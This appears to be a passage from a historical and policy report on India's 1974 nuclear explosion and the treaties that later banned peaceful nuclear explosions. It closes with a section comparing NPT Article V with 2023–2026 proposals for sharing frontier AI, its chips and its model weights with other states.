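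Other estimates were more cautious. In January 1965 Bhabha told Jerome Wiesner, a former science adviser to President Kennedy, that a crude device would cost about $10 million to make and test. The British panel estimated that a single small test would cost about £1 million ($2.8 million), which was negligible compared with what India had already invested in its nuclear programme.

A small group at Trombay studied underground explosions from the mid-1960s. In late 1968 Sarabhai approved Purnima, an experimental plutonium-fuelled reactor based on a Soviet design. Indian physicists used it to learn how long neutrons survived in plutonium and which materials reflected them best. They needed this knowledge for the advanced power reactors they were planning, and it was equally useful for designing a bomb.

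Nobody outside India knew when the government decided to go ahead, and the date is still partly conjecture. George Perkovich, an American historian of the programme quoted by the National Security Archive, thinks support in principle had firmed up by late 1971 and work on the components began in spring 1972. On 7 September 1972 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi toured the Trombay research centre and told the scientists to build the device and prepare a test. She gave this approval orally, according to *India's Nuclear Weapons Program*, an online history from the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The participants deliberately kept few records, so historians depend heavily on what those involved said many years later.

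American intelligence received several reports of an approaching test in early 1972, and in June a Japanese diplomat correctly named the desert where it would take place. Two months later, an official American estimate put the chance that India had decided to test at "roughly even", which a review after the explosion criticised as too low. Gathering more evidence was not a priority for the Nixon White House, which was occupied with Vietnam, China and the Soviet Union. In September 1972, Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was sent a study that recommended doing what was possible to avert or delay a test, but it stayed on his desk. Its drafters were not hopeful, and feared that visible American pressure would make India test sooner.

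The scientists at Trombay were short of plutonium. A leak had closed the separation plant in 1970, and most of the stock was in the Purnima reactor. In January 1973 Raja Ramanna, who directed the research centre and led the project, had the reactor shut down after eight months of operation so that his team could use some of its fuel. Purnima held 18 kg, and a device of this type needed about 6 kg, so India could have made three at most.

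The rest of the work was done in secret. No more than 75 scientists and engineers took part between 1967 and 1974. Army engineers dug the shaft believing it was a well, and in January 1974 they struck water. They had to start again at an abandoned village whose inhabitants had dug several dry wells. The part of the device that released the first neutrons was not ready until around 4 May, and two of the scientists took it most of the way to the desert in a thermos flask on a scheduled passenger flight.

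The finished device weighed 1,400 kg. The team lowered it 107 metres into the ground near Pokhran and fired it at 8.05 on the morning of 18 May. The explosion left a crater with a radius of about 47 metres. How powerful it was remains in dispute:

| Source of the estimate | Yield in kilotons |
|---|---|
| Indian government | 12, later 13 |
| Press reports | 2 to 20 |
| Analysts using seismic waves | 4 to 6 |
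| Analysis of the crater | About 8 |
| P. K. Iyengar, Ramanna's deputy, years later | 8 to 10 |

The Nuclear Weapon Archive favours a yield of 8 kilotons, and both Iyengar and Homi Sethna, another project leader, have conceded that the official figure was exaggerated.

### The evidence for a civil purpose

Before the test, Gandhi had said publicly only that India was studying the peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, including their effects on geology and the environment. Afterward, India offered scientific results to support its claim that the explosion was peaceful. At the IAEA's technical meeting in January 1975, Ramanna and his colleague R. Chidambaram presented it as an experiment in how rock breaks and moves. Both engineers working on mining or excavation and anyone planning another underground weapon test would need such data.

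The National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (2006) summarises Nordyke's analysis of the Indian claims, made at Livermore eleven days after the explosion. From the reported depth, the size of the crater and the absence of escaping gas, he inferred that India had fired the device in hard, dry rock, the kind that engineers might want to excavate with nuclear explosives. This was consistent with a civil experiment but did not prove that it was one. He also accepted India's figures, including a yield of 10 to 15 kilotons that now looks too high.

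India's conduct fits the label less well. The team had not drilled to examine the ground before digging its first shaft, which is surprising for an experiment on rock, even allowing for secrecy. Unlike the United States and the Soviet Union, India did not follow its 1974 explosion with further experiments, and its next nuclear explosions were the weapon tests of 1998. Within a month of the 1974 explosion, some Indians doubted their government's claim that its intentions were strictly peaceful.

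Ramanna gave up the claim in October 1997, when he told the Press Trust of India, "The Pokhran test was a bomb, I can tell you now," and said it had been "not all that peaceful". He compared the explosion to a gun, which remains a gun whether someone fires it at a person or at the ground. He said this 23 years after the test, but he had led the project, and American officials had been making the same argument to India since 1967. His admission does not mean that India had a usable weapon in 1974. The device was an experimental assembly that the team put together beside the shaft, and the government made no basic decision to produce nuclear weapons until the 1980s.

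### Why India exploded a device

In private, Indian officials most often gave security as the explanation. By the end of 1966 China had test-fired a nuclear-armed missile, and in June 1967 it exploded a hydrogen bomb. It had also threatened to open a second front during India's war with Pakistan in 1965, and its troops clashed with Indian forces on the Sikkim border in 1967. At a meeting with American scientists in New Delhi in June 1966, Sarabhai said that national security was his main concern and that India could not sign away its right to defend itself. V. C. Trivedi, India's delegate to the Geneva disarmament committee, told the same meeting that prestige was an easier problem to solve than security.

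Historians disagree about how far security concerns directed the programme. Perkovich has argued that the scientists were working without a national security strategy in the late 1960s. The National Interest's *The Recent Declassification of India's Secret 'Long Telegram'* disputes this, citing newly released papers in which Indian strategists worried about China's repeated tests. One is a note on nuclear policy, probably from 1968, by P. N. Haksar, Indira Gandhi's secretary.

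These papers show that officials were thinking about a deterrent, but India did not act as if it urgently needed one. Ten years passed between China's first test and India's. Gandhi did not ask her defence minister's opinion, and accounts differ on whether he heard of the test ten days beforehand or only afterwards. Sarkar takes the Chinese threat seriously, but she also finds that India did not rush to build weapons, because the dangers did not threaten its survival. She argues that the programme's leaders wanted freedom of action, so they acquired technologies with civil or military uses and avoided commitments that would rule out either.

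American analysts put more weight on prestige. In February 1972 the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the strongest incentive might be "the increased status of a nuclear power". The bureau had already judged that a test would have negligible strategic value, because India was years away from a credible deterrent against China. The analysts had no access to Gandhi's small circle, but their judgements help to explain why a single explosion could seem worthwhile without an arsenal to follow it.

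On the day of the test, the American embassy suggested that Gandhi had wanted to improve the public mood in India. The explosion did revive her popularity, which had declined since India's victory over Pakistan in 1971. But domestic trouble is a poor explanation for a decision she made in 1972, and it may not explain the timing either. The neutron source and the new shaft were finished in May 1974, so the team fired the device almost as soon as it could.

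The scientists' own ambitions mattered too. In the last meetings before the test, Ramanna, Sethna and the defence ministry's scientific adviser strongly supported going ahead. Gandhi's close advisers Haksar and Dhar opposed it to varying degrees, but she sided with the scientists.

The most likely account combines several of these motives. China's weapons gave the government a reason to keep a nuclear option open, and the scientists spent years turning that option into a device. Once it was ready, Gandhi could gain prestige by exploding it, and by calling the explosion peaceful she could still deny that India had become a nuclear-weapon power. Some of the scientists probably had a real interest in canals and mines in the 1960s, but there is little sign that it influenced her decision.

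### Whether supplied explosions would have stopped India

A decade before the test, American officials considered offering India nuclear explosions. In November 1964, a month after China's first explosion, AEC commissioner John Palfrey sent the State Department a paper on nuclear cooperation with India. According to Battle's *India and Pakistan*, a collection of declassified documents, the paper's premise was that raising India's scientific prestige might dissuade it from building a bomb. The proposals included joint Plowshare projects.

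Wiesner made a similar suggestion after visiting India in early 1965. Bhabha had told him he was particularly interested in using underground explosions to create harbours and reservoirs. Palfrey was willing to consider the idea, but the arms-control specialist Spurgeon Keeny and others rejected it because of the risk of proliferation. The Johnson administration pursued cooperation in other fields instead, especially space.

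A joint project would have let Indian scientists take part in the work and share the credit. The explosion service in Article V, which American officials devised two years later, avoided Keeny's objection by leaving the supplier in control of the device and its design. But that control also removed what would have made the offer attractive to Bhabha, because India's scientists would have gained no expertise from a harbour dug by foreigners, and its government would have gained little prestige.

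Shaker believed that a fair supply of explosions would remove any honest reason for a state to build its own. The costs in India's case support his view. The British panel's estimate of the cost of one Indian test was eight times the AEC's projected charge for a 10-kiloton explosive. If India could have ordered explosions at the AEC's price, the government would have found it very hard to justify its own device as a contribution to civil engineering.

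However, India had rejected the ban on principle during the treaty talks, and its private discussions with the nuclear powers were mostly about protection from China. In April 1967 Gandhi sent Sarabhai and L. K. Jha, then her secretary, to Washington, Moscow, Paris and London to ask about guarantees against nuclear attack. After the tour, Jha advised her that India should not permanently give up the right to make nuclear weapons, "guarantee or no guarantee". An offer to dig harbours was very unlikely to persuade India to renounce the bomb if a promise of protection from both superpowers would not have done so.

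India also had reason to doubt that supply would be reliable. Between late 1965 and April 1966, two White House officials, Robert Komer and McGeorge Bundy, held up a contract for American fuel for the Tarapur nuclear power station. Komer thought the delay might "help soften up the Indians" on non-proliferation. Less than two years later, American delegates in Geneva were assuring other governments that the United States would not use the explosion service for political bargaining.

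A working service would therefore probably not have prevented the explosion. But if India could have had explosions supplied to it, it would have had more trouble persuading foreign governments that its own device was civil, and could have expected harsher penalties. In 1972 American analysts thought the risk of losing foreign aid was already one of the main things holding India back. Haksar and Dhar opposed the test even though India could call it peaceful, and the prospect of harsher penalties would have strengthened their case. It is impossible to know whether that would have changed Gandhi's mind.

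India's case is also weak evidence about countries with no interest in weapons. A government that wanted only to excavate a harbour would have had no reason to build its own device if it could buy the explosion, but no such government was close to building one.

### What the suppliers did next

Canada ended all nuclear cooperation with India. Mazer (2016), in *The Evolution of Canadian Agreements for Co-Operation in Nuclear Weapons and Technology*, concludes that the explosion showed that moral suasion was not enough to keep nuclear exports peaceful. Battle notes that India lost much of the foreign technical help that had sustained its civil programme. The loss would have been greater if the other suppliers had followed Canada. The Soviet Union had tried to discourage India from testing, but did not criticise it afterwards, and supplied the reactor fuel and equipment that Canada was withholding.

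The United States at first responded mildly. Secretary of State Kissinger was negotiating in the Middle East when the news arrived, and he preferred a restrained statement to a public rebuke. In September 1972 a State Department official had warned that a weak reaction to an Indian explosion would suggest that the United States would acquiesce if other countries did the same. But a strong reaction would have been awkward, because American officials believed that the plutonium had come from CIRUS, and accusing India of breaking its contract would have drawn attention to the American heavy water in the reactor.

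Congress eventually took a harder line with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The act made nuclear exports conditional on full-scope safeguards, under which the buyer must accept inspection of all its nuclear activities, not only the items it imports. Leventhal (2005) argued in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* that the law would not exist without CIRUS and the discovery of the American role in supplying it. He campaigned against proliferation and may have overstated the effect of a single case, but the law did address the weakness that India had used.

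The exporting countries also began to coordinate. In 1974 they drew up a "trigger list" of items to be exported only under IAEA safeguards, as Carl Robichaud, a specialist in nuclear policy, recounts in Asterisk. A group of suppliers that first met in London became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and set voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. The guidelines it published in 1978 required buyers to promise explicitly not to use the listed items for any nuclear explosive device. A state that made this promise could no longer argue, as India had, that an explosion counted as a peaceful purpose.

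Robichaud also credits the test with spurring wider support for non-proliferation, and notes that NPT membership had grown from 46 states to 91 by 1975. But much of that growth must have come before the explosion, since the treaty had by then been in force for four years.

The test alarmed Pakistan, and India's description of it as peaceful probably reassured few Pakistanis. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had already decided to pursue a weapons programme in early 1972, and the test gave Pakistan a further reason to continue. By the mid-1970s, American intelligence reports indicated that the programme was active. Indian intelligence had learned of Bhutto's decision before the test, and one scholar, Jacques Hymans, thinks it may have encouraged Gandhi to go ahead.

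Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, also outside the NPT, likewise spoke of nuclear explosions for civil use. Argentina and Brazil claimed a right to such explosions, which let them defend a nuclear option without announcing a weapons programme. India signed nuclear cooperation agreements with both, this time as the supplier. Neither country exploded a device. South Africa began studying nuclear explosives in the early 1970s, officially for mining and other civil work. Its government later turned the programme to weapons and built six, which it gave up at the end of the 1980s.

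## How civil explosions were ruled out, 1974 to 2026

A limit on weapon tests does little if a government can avoid it by calling a test civil. Sweden had warned of this in 1968, and it became a practical problem in 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the size of their underground tests. Over the next 22 years, governments first restricted civil explosions to protect that limit, then agreed to ban them.

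### The gap in the 1974 treaty

On 3 July 1974, six weeks after India's explosion, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited each underground weapon test to 150 kilotons. Both had conducted many larger tests in the previous decade, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*.

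The limit did not apply to civil explosions. Article III of the treaty left them to a separate agreement, which the two governments were to negotiate "at the earliest possible time" (reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, 1974). Under the protocol, reproduced in the same source, any explosion at a declared test site counted as a weapon test, whatever its purpose. Until they reached that agreement, either government could have exploded a megaton device elsewhere by declaring a civil purpose, such as canal research.

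Before the treaty was signed, Fred Iklé, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, advised Kissinger to raise civil explosions on a trip to Moscow because a test ban and civil explosions were "closely interrelated". The U.S. Department of State's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* summarises his advice.

### The 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions

Talks on the separate agreement opened in Moscow on 7 October 1974 and took six rounds over 18 months. The two governments signed the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty on 28 May 1976. The official commentary in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet* (1976) states the treaty's premise that there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of a weapon and that of a civil explosive.

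The negotiators had tried to allow civil explosions above 150 kilotons without giving weapon designers any benefit that the 1974 treaty denied them. They failed, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, a briefing paper for American allies. The new treaty therefore set the same 150-kiloton limit for a single civil explosion.

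Canals needed rows of charges, so the treaty also allowed group explosions with a combined yield of up to 1.5 megatons. A group consisted of explosions so close together in place and time that distant seismometers could not reliably measure each one. This made a group a good place to hide an oversized weapon test, and the other side's rights of inspection increased with the planned yield:

| Planned total yield | Verification by the other side |
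|---|---|
| Below 100 kilotons | No observers; distant monitoring, with data on the site and the explosion |
| 100 to 150 kilotons | Observers to check the geology, if both governments agree they are needed |
| Group above 150 kilotons | Observers by right, who measure the yield of each explosion |
| Group of 500 to 1,500 kilotons | The same, plus local seismometers to detect a hidden extra explosion |

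Observers would measure a yield by using electrical equipment close to the device to record how fast the shock wave travelled through the rock. An agreed statement closed another way round the limit by specifying that testing a new explosive design did not count as a peaceful application, even if the design was meant for digging canals. Such tests had to take place at a weapon test site.

The briefing paper called these rules a breakthrough, because the Soviet Union had never before agreed to on-site observation on its own territory. In *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test-ban negotiations, Johnson (2009) quotes the Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev, who thought the rules may have prepared the ground for later inspection schemes. But nobody used them, because the Soviet Union never fired a civil explosion large enough to require observers, and the treaty did not enter into force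 until 11 December 1990, after both countries had ended their programmes.

The 150-kiloton limit was hard on large engineering projects. On the AEC's 1964 price list, a 150-kiloton explosive would have cost about $478,000, or about $3,200 per kiloton, against $300 per kiloton for a 2-megaton device. The limit therefore made explosive energy more than ten times as expensive for the largest projects. It also ruled out the designs for the Cape Keraudren harbour, which called for five 200-kiloton devices, and for the Qattara canal, whose smallest charges were about that size. The limit affected weapon designers less; John Edmonds, who later led the British delegation in test-ban talks, thought it did not seriously restrict the development of new weapons.

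The same treaty reaffirmed the promise in Article V of the NPT. Each side kept the right to carry out explosions in other countries that requested them, under the same limits and with international observation. In Article VII, each side also agreed to "continue to promote the development of the international agreement or agreements" that the NPT had provided for. The United States ended Plowshare the following year.

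### The Soviet offer of 1977

A complete ban on weapon tests would make the exemption for civil explosions much more dangerous. Under a common limit of 150 kilotons, a government gained little by disguising a weapon test, because it could conduct one of the same size openly. Under a complete ban, a civil explosion would be the only lawful way to learn from a nuclear explosion. When the president sent the 1974 and 1976 treaties to the US Senate, he said in his message that controls on civil explosions must be consistent with a future ban on all weapon tests, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*.

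President Jimmy Carter, who took office in January 1977, wanted to end both weapon tests and civil nuclear explosions. Leonard (2017), in a thesis on Carter's policy, quotes his proposal for a five-year halt that included "so-called 'peaceful'" explosions. The Soviet Union disagreed. Early that year, the U.S. Department of State's *Paper Prepared by the Special Coordination Committee Working Group on Nuclear Testing* noted that the Soviet draft test ban before the UN offered voluntary inspections but did not cover civil explosions.

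The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened formal talks in Geneva on 3 October 1977. They disagreed on three matters of principle: civil explosions, how intrusive inspections should be, and whether the treaty should wait for France and China to join.

The Soviet position changed within a month. The head of the delegation, Igor Morokhov, went home for a weekend and returned on 26 October with new proposals, but said he could not present them until the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had made a speech. On the morning of the speech, 2 November, the Soviet delegation offered to suspend civil explosions under a protocol to the test ban. *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Warnke)* described the offer to Carter as part of a "breakthrough". A week later Brezhnev told the American ambassador that the decision had not been easy, because "it directly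 affects our national economic plan".

Brezhnev had reason to emphasise the sacrifice, since he wanted concessions in return. But Soviet ministries were using explosions for gas storage and seismic surveys, so the sacrifice was probably real. He offered only to suspend civil explosions, which meant they could resume later, and the offer depended on agreement on the rest of the treaty. The Soviet Union continued its civil programme during the talks, and the Kraton-3 explosion, which leaked radioactive material, took place nine months after the offer.

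The talks failed for reasons other than civil explosions. American weapon scientists and military leaders argued that the United States could not verify a ban on small tests and needed occasional explosions to check its stockpile. Carter reduced the proposed duration of the ban from five years to three and agreed to permit very small explosions, but the compromise satisfied nobody. Relations with Moscow then deteriorated. After Ronald Reagan's election in November 1980, the United States asked to suspend the talks, and his administration formally withdrew in 1982.

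### China's defence of civil explosions

Negotiations on a test ban for all countries began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, the successor to the Geneva disarmament committee. By then neither of the original suppliers had a civil programme to protect. Only China insisted on an exemption for civil explosions.

China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that disarmament treaties should not obstruct peaceful science. He said that China, with a large population and limited energy and minerals per person, could not permanently give up a technology that might prove useful. A senior Chinese general acknowledged that the Americans and Soviets had abandoned civil explosions amid environmental concerns and with little economic benefit, but he did not think this ruled out future benefits. Brazil had argued similarly in 1967, when it refused to give up a technology before anyone knew its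 value.

China proposed that only nuclear-weapon states should carry out civil explosions, under strict international monitoring. India responded with an amendment extending the right to states that had already conducted a peaceful nuclear explosion, which meant India. Johnson thinks India wanted recognition as a nuclear power and, since it did not expect to get it, also hoped to make trouble for China. Pakistan, though close to China, opposed any exemption that could help India.

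Most delegates at first assumed that China would eventually trade its demand for something else. When it did not, they began to fear that it would reject the whole treaty, and several compromises appeared:

| Proposal in 1996 | Conditions for a civil explosion |
|---|---|
| Russian idea, never formally tabled | A suspension until explosions could take place without military benefit |
| Iran's draft treaty, 22 February | Exceptional circumstances, a demonstrated civil benefit and approval by four-fifths of the parties |
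| China's proposal, 18 June | Every review conference considers the question; permission by consensus, with no military benefit |
| Final text, 28 June | A party must request it; consensus at a review conference, then an amendment that requires consensus again |

Iran's draft initially attracted states opposed to civil explosions, because they thought nobody would ever meet its conditions. But a state preparing a request would need to show that its device served a purely civil purpose, and could claim a right to do the necessary research. Giving all parties this right would let non-nuclear-weapon states design nuclear explosives, which the NPT forbids. Limiting it to nuclear-weapon states would still give their laboratories a new reason to continue designing devices under a treaty intended to stop such work.

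Johnson credits campaigners with alerting delegates to this problem. She was reporting on the negotiations for a group of disarmament organisations and had earlier campaigned for Greenpeace against testing, so she may overstate the campaigners' influence. But Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and Mexico did lead a growing group of states against the Iranian and Russian approaches.

Mexico had written the first version of Article V in 1967 to guarantee access to civil explosions, but its deputy foreign minister, Sergio González Gálvez, now wanted the test ban to prohibit them. He suggested that if the technology ever became useful, China could rely on the test ban's ordinary amendment procedure.

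China then bargained with the other four nuclear-weapon states for an exemption. It offered to accept the proposed wording of the basic ban in return for an article that would let the parties permit civil explosions by consensus. News of the offer leaked, and other delegations and campaigners mobilised against it. The chairman of the negotiations, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, left civil explosions out of his draft of 28 May. On 6 June Sha announced that China could accept a temporary ban.

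Canada worked with China on wording that would let China concede without appearing to abandon its position. Their text moved the provision on peaceful nuclear explosions from the beginning of the treaty to Article VIII, on review conferences, and a conference would discuss such explosions only if a state asked it to. Ramaker put the text in his draft of 28 June, and it became part of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which opened for signature on 24 September 1996.

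### A condition that nobody expects to meet

Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Its final clause also prohibits encouraging or taking part in one, so a party could not supply an explosion even to a country outside the treaty. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces both undertakings.

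Article VIII lets a review conference consider civil explosions, but any amendment to permit them must "preclude any military benefits". Every party at the conference would have to agree to begin work on an amendment, and every party would then have to accept it.

The ban on military benefits is the harder requirement. A government could reduce the benefit by using an old design and taking few measurements, but a successful explosion would still show that the design worked, which is useful to know about an ageing stockpile. Publishing the design would let others learn as much as the government did, but it would also spread knowledge of how to make a bomb. American and Soviet experts had spent 18 months on an easier version of this problem without solving it, when their countries could still test weapons of up to 150 kilotons.

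Mexico had likewise read the Treaty of Tlatelolco as allowing peaceful explosions only with a device that nobody could build. In both cases a government could say it had preserved the right to such explosions, and its neighbours could be confident that nobody would use it.

### What became of Article V

The NPT's parties began to revise their view of Article V before the test ban was finished. At their 1995 review conference, the committee responsible for the article drafted a text stating that the article's potential benefits had not materialised. It also noted environmental and proliferation concerns and recorded that the IAEA had received no requests for explosion services since the treaty entered into force. The few earlier enquiries had been only for information or advice. The conference extended the NPT indefinitely but could not agree on a final declaration reviewing how the treaty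 had worked, so the committee's text never became a joint position of the parties.

The final document of the 2000 NPT Review Conference, adopted by consensus, affirms that Article V is to be interpreted in the light of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits civil nuclear explosions. The parties did not amend the article, which would have required a difficult ratification process, and its wording has not changed since 1968.

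The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states with nuclear facilities. At the end of 2008, 180 states had signed it and 148 had ratified it, but nine of the 44 had not ratified. By 2024 the totals had risen to 187 and 178. Indonesia's ratification in 2012 reduced the number of holdouts among the 44 to eight, but Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, returning the number to nine. The other eight are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States.

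*Tried and tested*, a European Leadership Network paper by Ajudeonu, Albalawi and colleagues (2025), describes the pressure on the test ban treaty. Russian officials justified revoking their country's ratification as restoring parity with the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had told the Pentagon to "start nuclear testing on an equal basis" with Russia and China. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions. The United States then voted for the first time against a UN resolution supporting the test ban, and was the only country to vote against it.

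All five nuclear-weapon states have nevertheless signed the treaty, and Ajudeonu and colleagues note that under international law, signatories are generally expected not to defeat a treaty's purpose. A state can end this obligation by making clear that it will not join, so a signature offers less protection than ratification. The current disputes are about weapon tests, and none of these governments has revived the case for digging canals with nuclear explosives.

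The NPT's latest review conference ended on 22 May 2026, the third in a row without an agreed outcome. *Three Strikes* (2026), a commentary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, discusses the dispute over disarmament, the strikes on Iran and the growth of China's arsenal, but not peaceful explosions. The omission shows how little attention Article V now receives, although delegates may have raised it as a minor item that a short commentary left out. NTI describes the treaty's bargain as giving up weapons in return for peaceful technology and disarmament, whereas in 1968 several delegations counted civil explosions as a separate part of their compensation.

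### Was the promise broken?

Article V imposes two duties. States must ensure access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, and they must begin early negotiations on an international agreement. The case for breach is different for each duty.

The duty to negotiate an agreement did not depend on whether the technology worked, but governments never concluded one. In 1976 the two main suppliers promised to keep promoting an agreement, and by late 1977 they were negotiating over how to stop civil explosions. A government accused of breach could answer that the IAEA discussions were a start and that Article V set no deadline for finishing. This defence is reasonable for the early years, when the agency produced procedures and rules for observers, but weaker for the years after the advisory group reported in 1977, when the work led to no agreement.

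The accusation that suppliers broke their duty to provide the benefits rests on what they did later. The United States closed its programme while the promise was still in force. All five nuclear-weapon states then signed a treaty under which they would never take part in a civil explosion anywhere, and a state can hardly "ensure" that a service is available while promising other countries not to provide it.

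The suppliers' best defence is that the condition for this duty never arose. Article V promised only "potential benefits", and on the American reading of 1969 and 1970 it covered applications already in commercial use, which the United States never had. The Soviet Union came closer with its gas-storage cavities, but there is no record of it refusing one to a non-nuclear-weapon state. The rule against discrimination does not support the case against them either, because American companies, like foreign governments, could not buy explosions.

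The weakness of this defence is that the suppliers controlled whether the condition would ever arise. But Article V did not require them to continue their research, and delegates knew this in 1968. The Americans also had strong reasons to stop, including craters that might collapse and gas that nobody could sell. If they had been hiding a successful technology to avoid sharing it, the case for breach would be much stronger.

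One can also argue that the parties let the promise lapse by agreement. In Geneva in 1996, almost every delegation, including many from states that were meant to receive the explosion service, opposed the exemption China wanted for peaceful explosions. Those states had good reason to give up the service, because nobody had managed to make it useful and a test ban would also restrict the nuclear-weapon states, which many of them had sought for decades. The parties confirmed the change in 2000, and international law allows later agreements between the parties to guide how a treaty is interpreted.

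Article V remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, however, and the interpretation agreed in 2000 relies on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which may never enter into force. If governments abandoned that ban, a non-nuclear-weapon state could argue that Article V had regained its original meaning. The state would still need a supplier with a working application, and a project that complied with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty.

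Suppliers probably did not breach Article V by failing to provide explosions before 1996, because none had refused a request for a developed application. The failure to conclude the international agreement is harder to excuse, though it deprived nobody of an explosion that was otherwise available. Since 2000, the parties' interpretation of the article has made it very difficult for any of them to claim that the others still owe it an explosion.

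## Offers of frontier AI to states that do not build it, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have proposed a bargain similar to the one Article V belonged to, in which the states leading in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, would share its benefits with other states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, says the main reason is that sharing the technology could persuade states that are behind to join an agreement. It also cites an argument that leading states might welcome the arrangement because it would increase their share of the world market.

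Most states could not build frontier AI on their own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimated that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times as much computation as OpenAI had used for GPT-4. The data centre would need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, and the cumulative investment would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. A poor country would give up very little by promising not to attempt this, but a few rich states would give up a real option, and their promises matter most to the suppliers.

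### What a supplier could hand over

A supplier can run a model itself and hand over only finished results, such as a flood forecast or a candidate drug. It can offer a frontier AI service, in which the recipient sends its own requests to a model on the supplier's computers and receives the outputs. It can also reserve part of a data centre for the recipient, or export the specialised chips used to train and run models. It can also hand over the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model without involving its developer.

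| What the supplier provides | What the recipient could do alone if supply stopped |
|---|---|
| Finished results | Keep using the results it has, but get no new ones |
| Hosted use of a model | Keep past outputs, but run nothing that depends on the model |
| Reserved computing capacity | Take its data and any models of its own elsewhere, if it can find other chips |
| Chips on its own territory | Run any model it holds and train smaller ones until the chips wear out or become obsolete |
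| Model weights | Run and modify that model indefinitely, if it has chips, but get no newer version |

Hosted use gives the recipient far more choice than finished results do, but it also makes the recipient more dependent on the supplier. If a government's tax offices and hospitals rely on a hosted model, they all lose it at once when the supplier withdraws it, which the supplier can do remotely. The supplier can also refuse some kinds of request while answering others, because every request passes through its computers. Reserved capacity protects the recipient from being crowded out when demand is high, but it does not prevent the supplier from restricting or withdrawing the service.

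Model weights are the hardest form of help to take back, since a recipient can copy them. In *Chips for Peace*, an essay on sharing AI among states that accept common safety rules, O'Keefe (2024) warned that a recipient might leave the agreement and "still walk away with shared assets", meaning computing hardware and weights. His list of possible help includes subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity for running them, training for local people and institutions, and cash, but not weights. He wanted benefits that would strengthen the recipient without letting it defect, and acknowledged that the tools for doing both might still need to be designed.

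### How far imported chips would go

How much independence a country would gain from a stock of chips depends on the size of the stock. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The institute favours a worldwide halt to the development of AI that far surpasses humans. The paper calculates that sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, could perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days. This assumes that the chips run at half their peak speed in low-precision arithmetic, which the paper calls realistic but optimistic.

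At the same speed and price, a training run lasting 90 days would require:

| Operations | Example | H100 chips | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Ceiling for new training in the superintelligence draft | 130 | $4 million |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model | 520 | $16 million |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 | 2,600 | $81 million |
| 10²⁶ | Threshold for extra regulatory scrutiny in 2024 | 13,000 | $406 million |

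These sums leave out buildings, electricity, data, staff and failed attempts, so the real cost would be considerably higher. Even so, a medium-sized country with a few thousand chips could train its own models to a level that would have counted as advanced not long ago.

Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is out of date within years or even months. A supplier could therefore keep a state from competing at the frontier by refusing to sell it new ones. But older chips can become more useful as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If this continued for three years, the largest run in the table would need about 480 chips instead of 13,000. A country that lost its supply would fall behind the frontier, but if it learned the new methods, it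 could still reach where the frontier had been a few years earlier.

Under some proposals, a government would also have less control over the chips it owns than it does today, and could need others' permission to run them. The superintelligence draft would have inspectors monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into larger data centres and use them remotely. The draft also allows for devices that let the agreement's governing council switch chips off if it cannot verify how their owner is using them.

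### The duty to supply

The proposals differ in whether they would require anyone to provide AI or would merely allow it. O'Keefe's essay goes furthest towards a requirement, since the states that stand to gain most from frontier AI "would be obligated to contribute to programs" that spread its benefits, especially to member states in the Global South. The essay does not fix the size of the contribution. O'Keefe thought the likely recipients should lead in defining commitments they would find attractive. He wanted the commitments to be ambitious because some people in the Global South feel that programmes such as the IAEA's have fallen short of their promises, and because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

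The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) has a benefit clause whose wording is very close to Article V. Each party promises to work in good faith with the others towards "effective measures to ensure that potential benefits" of safe AI reach the whole world. But a state could fulfil this promise by taking part sincerely in talks that produced nothing, so the obligation is closer to the "co-operate" of January 1968 than to the final text of Article V.

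Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which he describes as an NPT for AI, members would promise not to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safety rules. Compliant states "are then permitted to accumulate large amounts of compute via purchases", but nobody would have to sell to them. Belfield noted that the best chips were in short supply, so a state could pass every inspection and still have to wait for them. However, he wanted the agency to promote access and benefit-sharing as well as safety, a dual role like the IAEA's.

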